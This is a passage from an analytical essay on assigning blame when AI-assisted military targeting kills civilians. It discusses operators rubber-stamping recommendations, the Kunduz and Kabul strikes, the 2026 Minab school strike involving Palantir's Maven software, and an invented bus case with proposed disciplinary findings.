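The commander should also examine what she has tolerated. Suppose two operators each approve a strike recommendation in four seconds without opening the second source, and one of the targets turns out to be a civilian bus. The law may punish the deadly mistake more severely, but both operators neglected the same duty. If she disciplines only the one who hit the bus, the rest of the shift will learn that they can skip the check as long as they are lucky. If she had praised such fast approvals for a month, she has little standing to punish the first one that went wrong.

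### Blaming the machine and blaming the operator

If software wrongly identifies something as a carrier, that error may explain a mistake by the person whose job was to check the software, but it doesn't excuse it. The same applies to officers. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, and for compliance with the law, whatever automated tool they use. This establishes who is in charge, but not whether a particular operator did anything wrong.

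The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the institutions behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

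An investigator can guard against both dangers by asking whether the operator had the necessary information, enough time to use it and the authority to stop the strike. If he had all three, the software's mistake is a weak excuse. If he lacked one, the investigator should look for whoever left him without it. As in the training exercises, other qualified operators can be given the same screen and the same amount of time, to see whether they make the same mistake. Because they may share his bad habits, the investigator should then have the test repeated with the full check, to see whether it would have caught the error.

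Elish's argument also applies to the brigade commander. She is the most senior person near the strike, and a ministry that sent her a faulty update may find it convenient for the inquiry to go no higher than her. But the term "moral crumple zone" can also be misused to excuse commanders for their own decisions, such as designing an unworkable review queue.

### Kunduz and Kabul

Neither of the best-known American precedents involved an autonomous weapon. People chose both targets.

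On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and 42 people died. The crew were looking for a different building, which the Taliban held. Equipment had failed on board, so the aircraft could not send video or exchange messages with headquarters as planned. After the crew moved away from a suspected missile threat, the coordinates led their sensor to an open field, and they picked a nearby building that seemed to fit the description. The military investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but did not call the attack a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. The military took administrative action against 16 people, including a general, ranging from counselling to removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans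 Frontières considered the punishment too light given the deaths.

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The strike team had followed an aid worker's white car for about eight hours, convinced that he was preparing a bomb attack. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias, poor communication and mistakes in carrying out the strike, but no violation of law. That December, the defence secretary accepted his commanders' recommendations, and nobody was punished.

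The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference in outcome very well. In Kunduz the investigators tied the failures to people who had broken particular rules, whereas in Kabul the department blamed a process. A process can be at fault, but if nobody in it has a definite duty to question the identification, an inquiry will find nobody who failed in that duty, and the next team may work the same way. A brigade that buys targeting software without assigning someone to question its identifications is likely to get a finding like the one on Kabul.

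### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The fullest account of the inquiry is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. It reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, though other counts differ.

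In March, news organisations reported a preliminary internal finding that American forces had hit the school by mistake. According to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school grounds had belonged to the neighbouring naval base until 2015. By September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

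The officials describe a series of missed chances. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The White House wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts.

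They also say that some personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and coordinating operations. The site was wrongly classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which then listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. If so, they took the lack of a warning as reassurance. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

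According to the officials, an AI-enabled system was part of the process that led to the strike. Nobody has shown publicly that it malfunctioned, that its AI rather than a person proposed the school, or that the strike would not have happened without it. These accounts also don't describe a weapon that chose the school by itself. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. The change is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

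A United Nations fact-finding mission went further than the Pentagon on the law. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's conclusion, published on 17 September, that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It also said that the attackers relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. The officials' account of a misclassified building did not mention this intelligence, but the two accounts could both be true. The mission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court needs, and it did not convict anyone.

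The military began its inquiry much as the steps above suggest. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that Central Command had appointed a general from outside the command to lead the inquiry. The results have been slow to appear. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. By September, officials were saying that the main report had been nearly complete for several months.

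In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which draws on The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't judge who failed in a duty or whether anyone should be disciplined.

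### Who answers for the bus

In this invented case, the brigade's inquiry can reach more definite findings. The software labelled a dusty bus in low sun as a carrier. A second drone's picture showed passengers boarding the bus, but the operator approved the strike after six seconds without opening that picture. An update two nights earlier had moved the second drone's picture from the main screen into a menu, and nobody had retrained the operators. At 7.35 the company commander had told the operator to clear 18 recommendations in nine minutes. The full check takes 40 seconds, so 18 checks need 12 minutes.

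The investigator gives six other operators the main image and six seconds to decide, and five approve the strike. With 40 seconds and the second image, all six refuse, so the check would have worked if the operator had done it.

He bears some blame. The brigade's order told operators to let unchecked recommendations lapse, so he could have checked 13 and dropped the rest. But his superior was pressing him and the situation had changed. It seems fair to remove him from the munitions until he has retrained, perhaps with a reprimand. The company commander deserves more serious action, because he knew how long the check took and had no authority to weaken it. A prosecutor should see the commander's file, in case his conduct was reckless.

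The brigade commander let her staff install the update without retraining anyone. Her superiors have to judge that failure, and they should ask the procurement office why it sent the update without a warning. The state can acknowledge the deaths and offer the families compensation as soon as it knows that its munition hit the bus, without waiting for any of these decisions.
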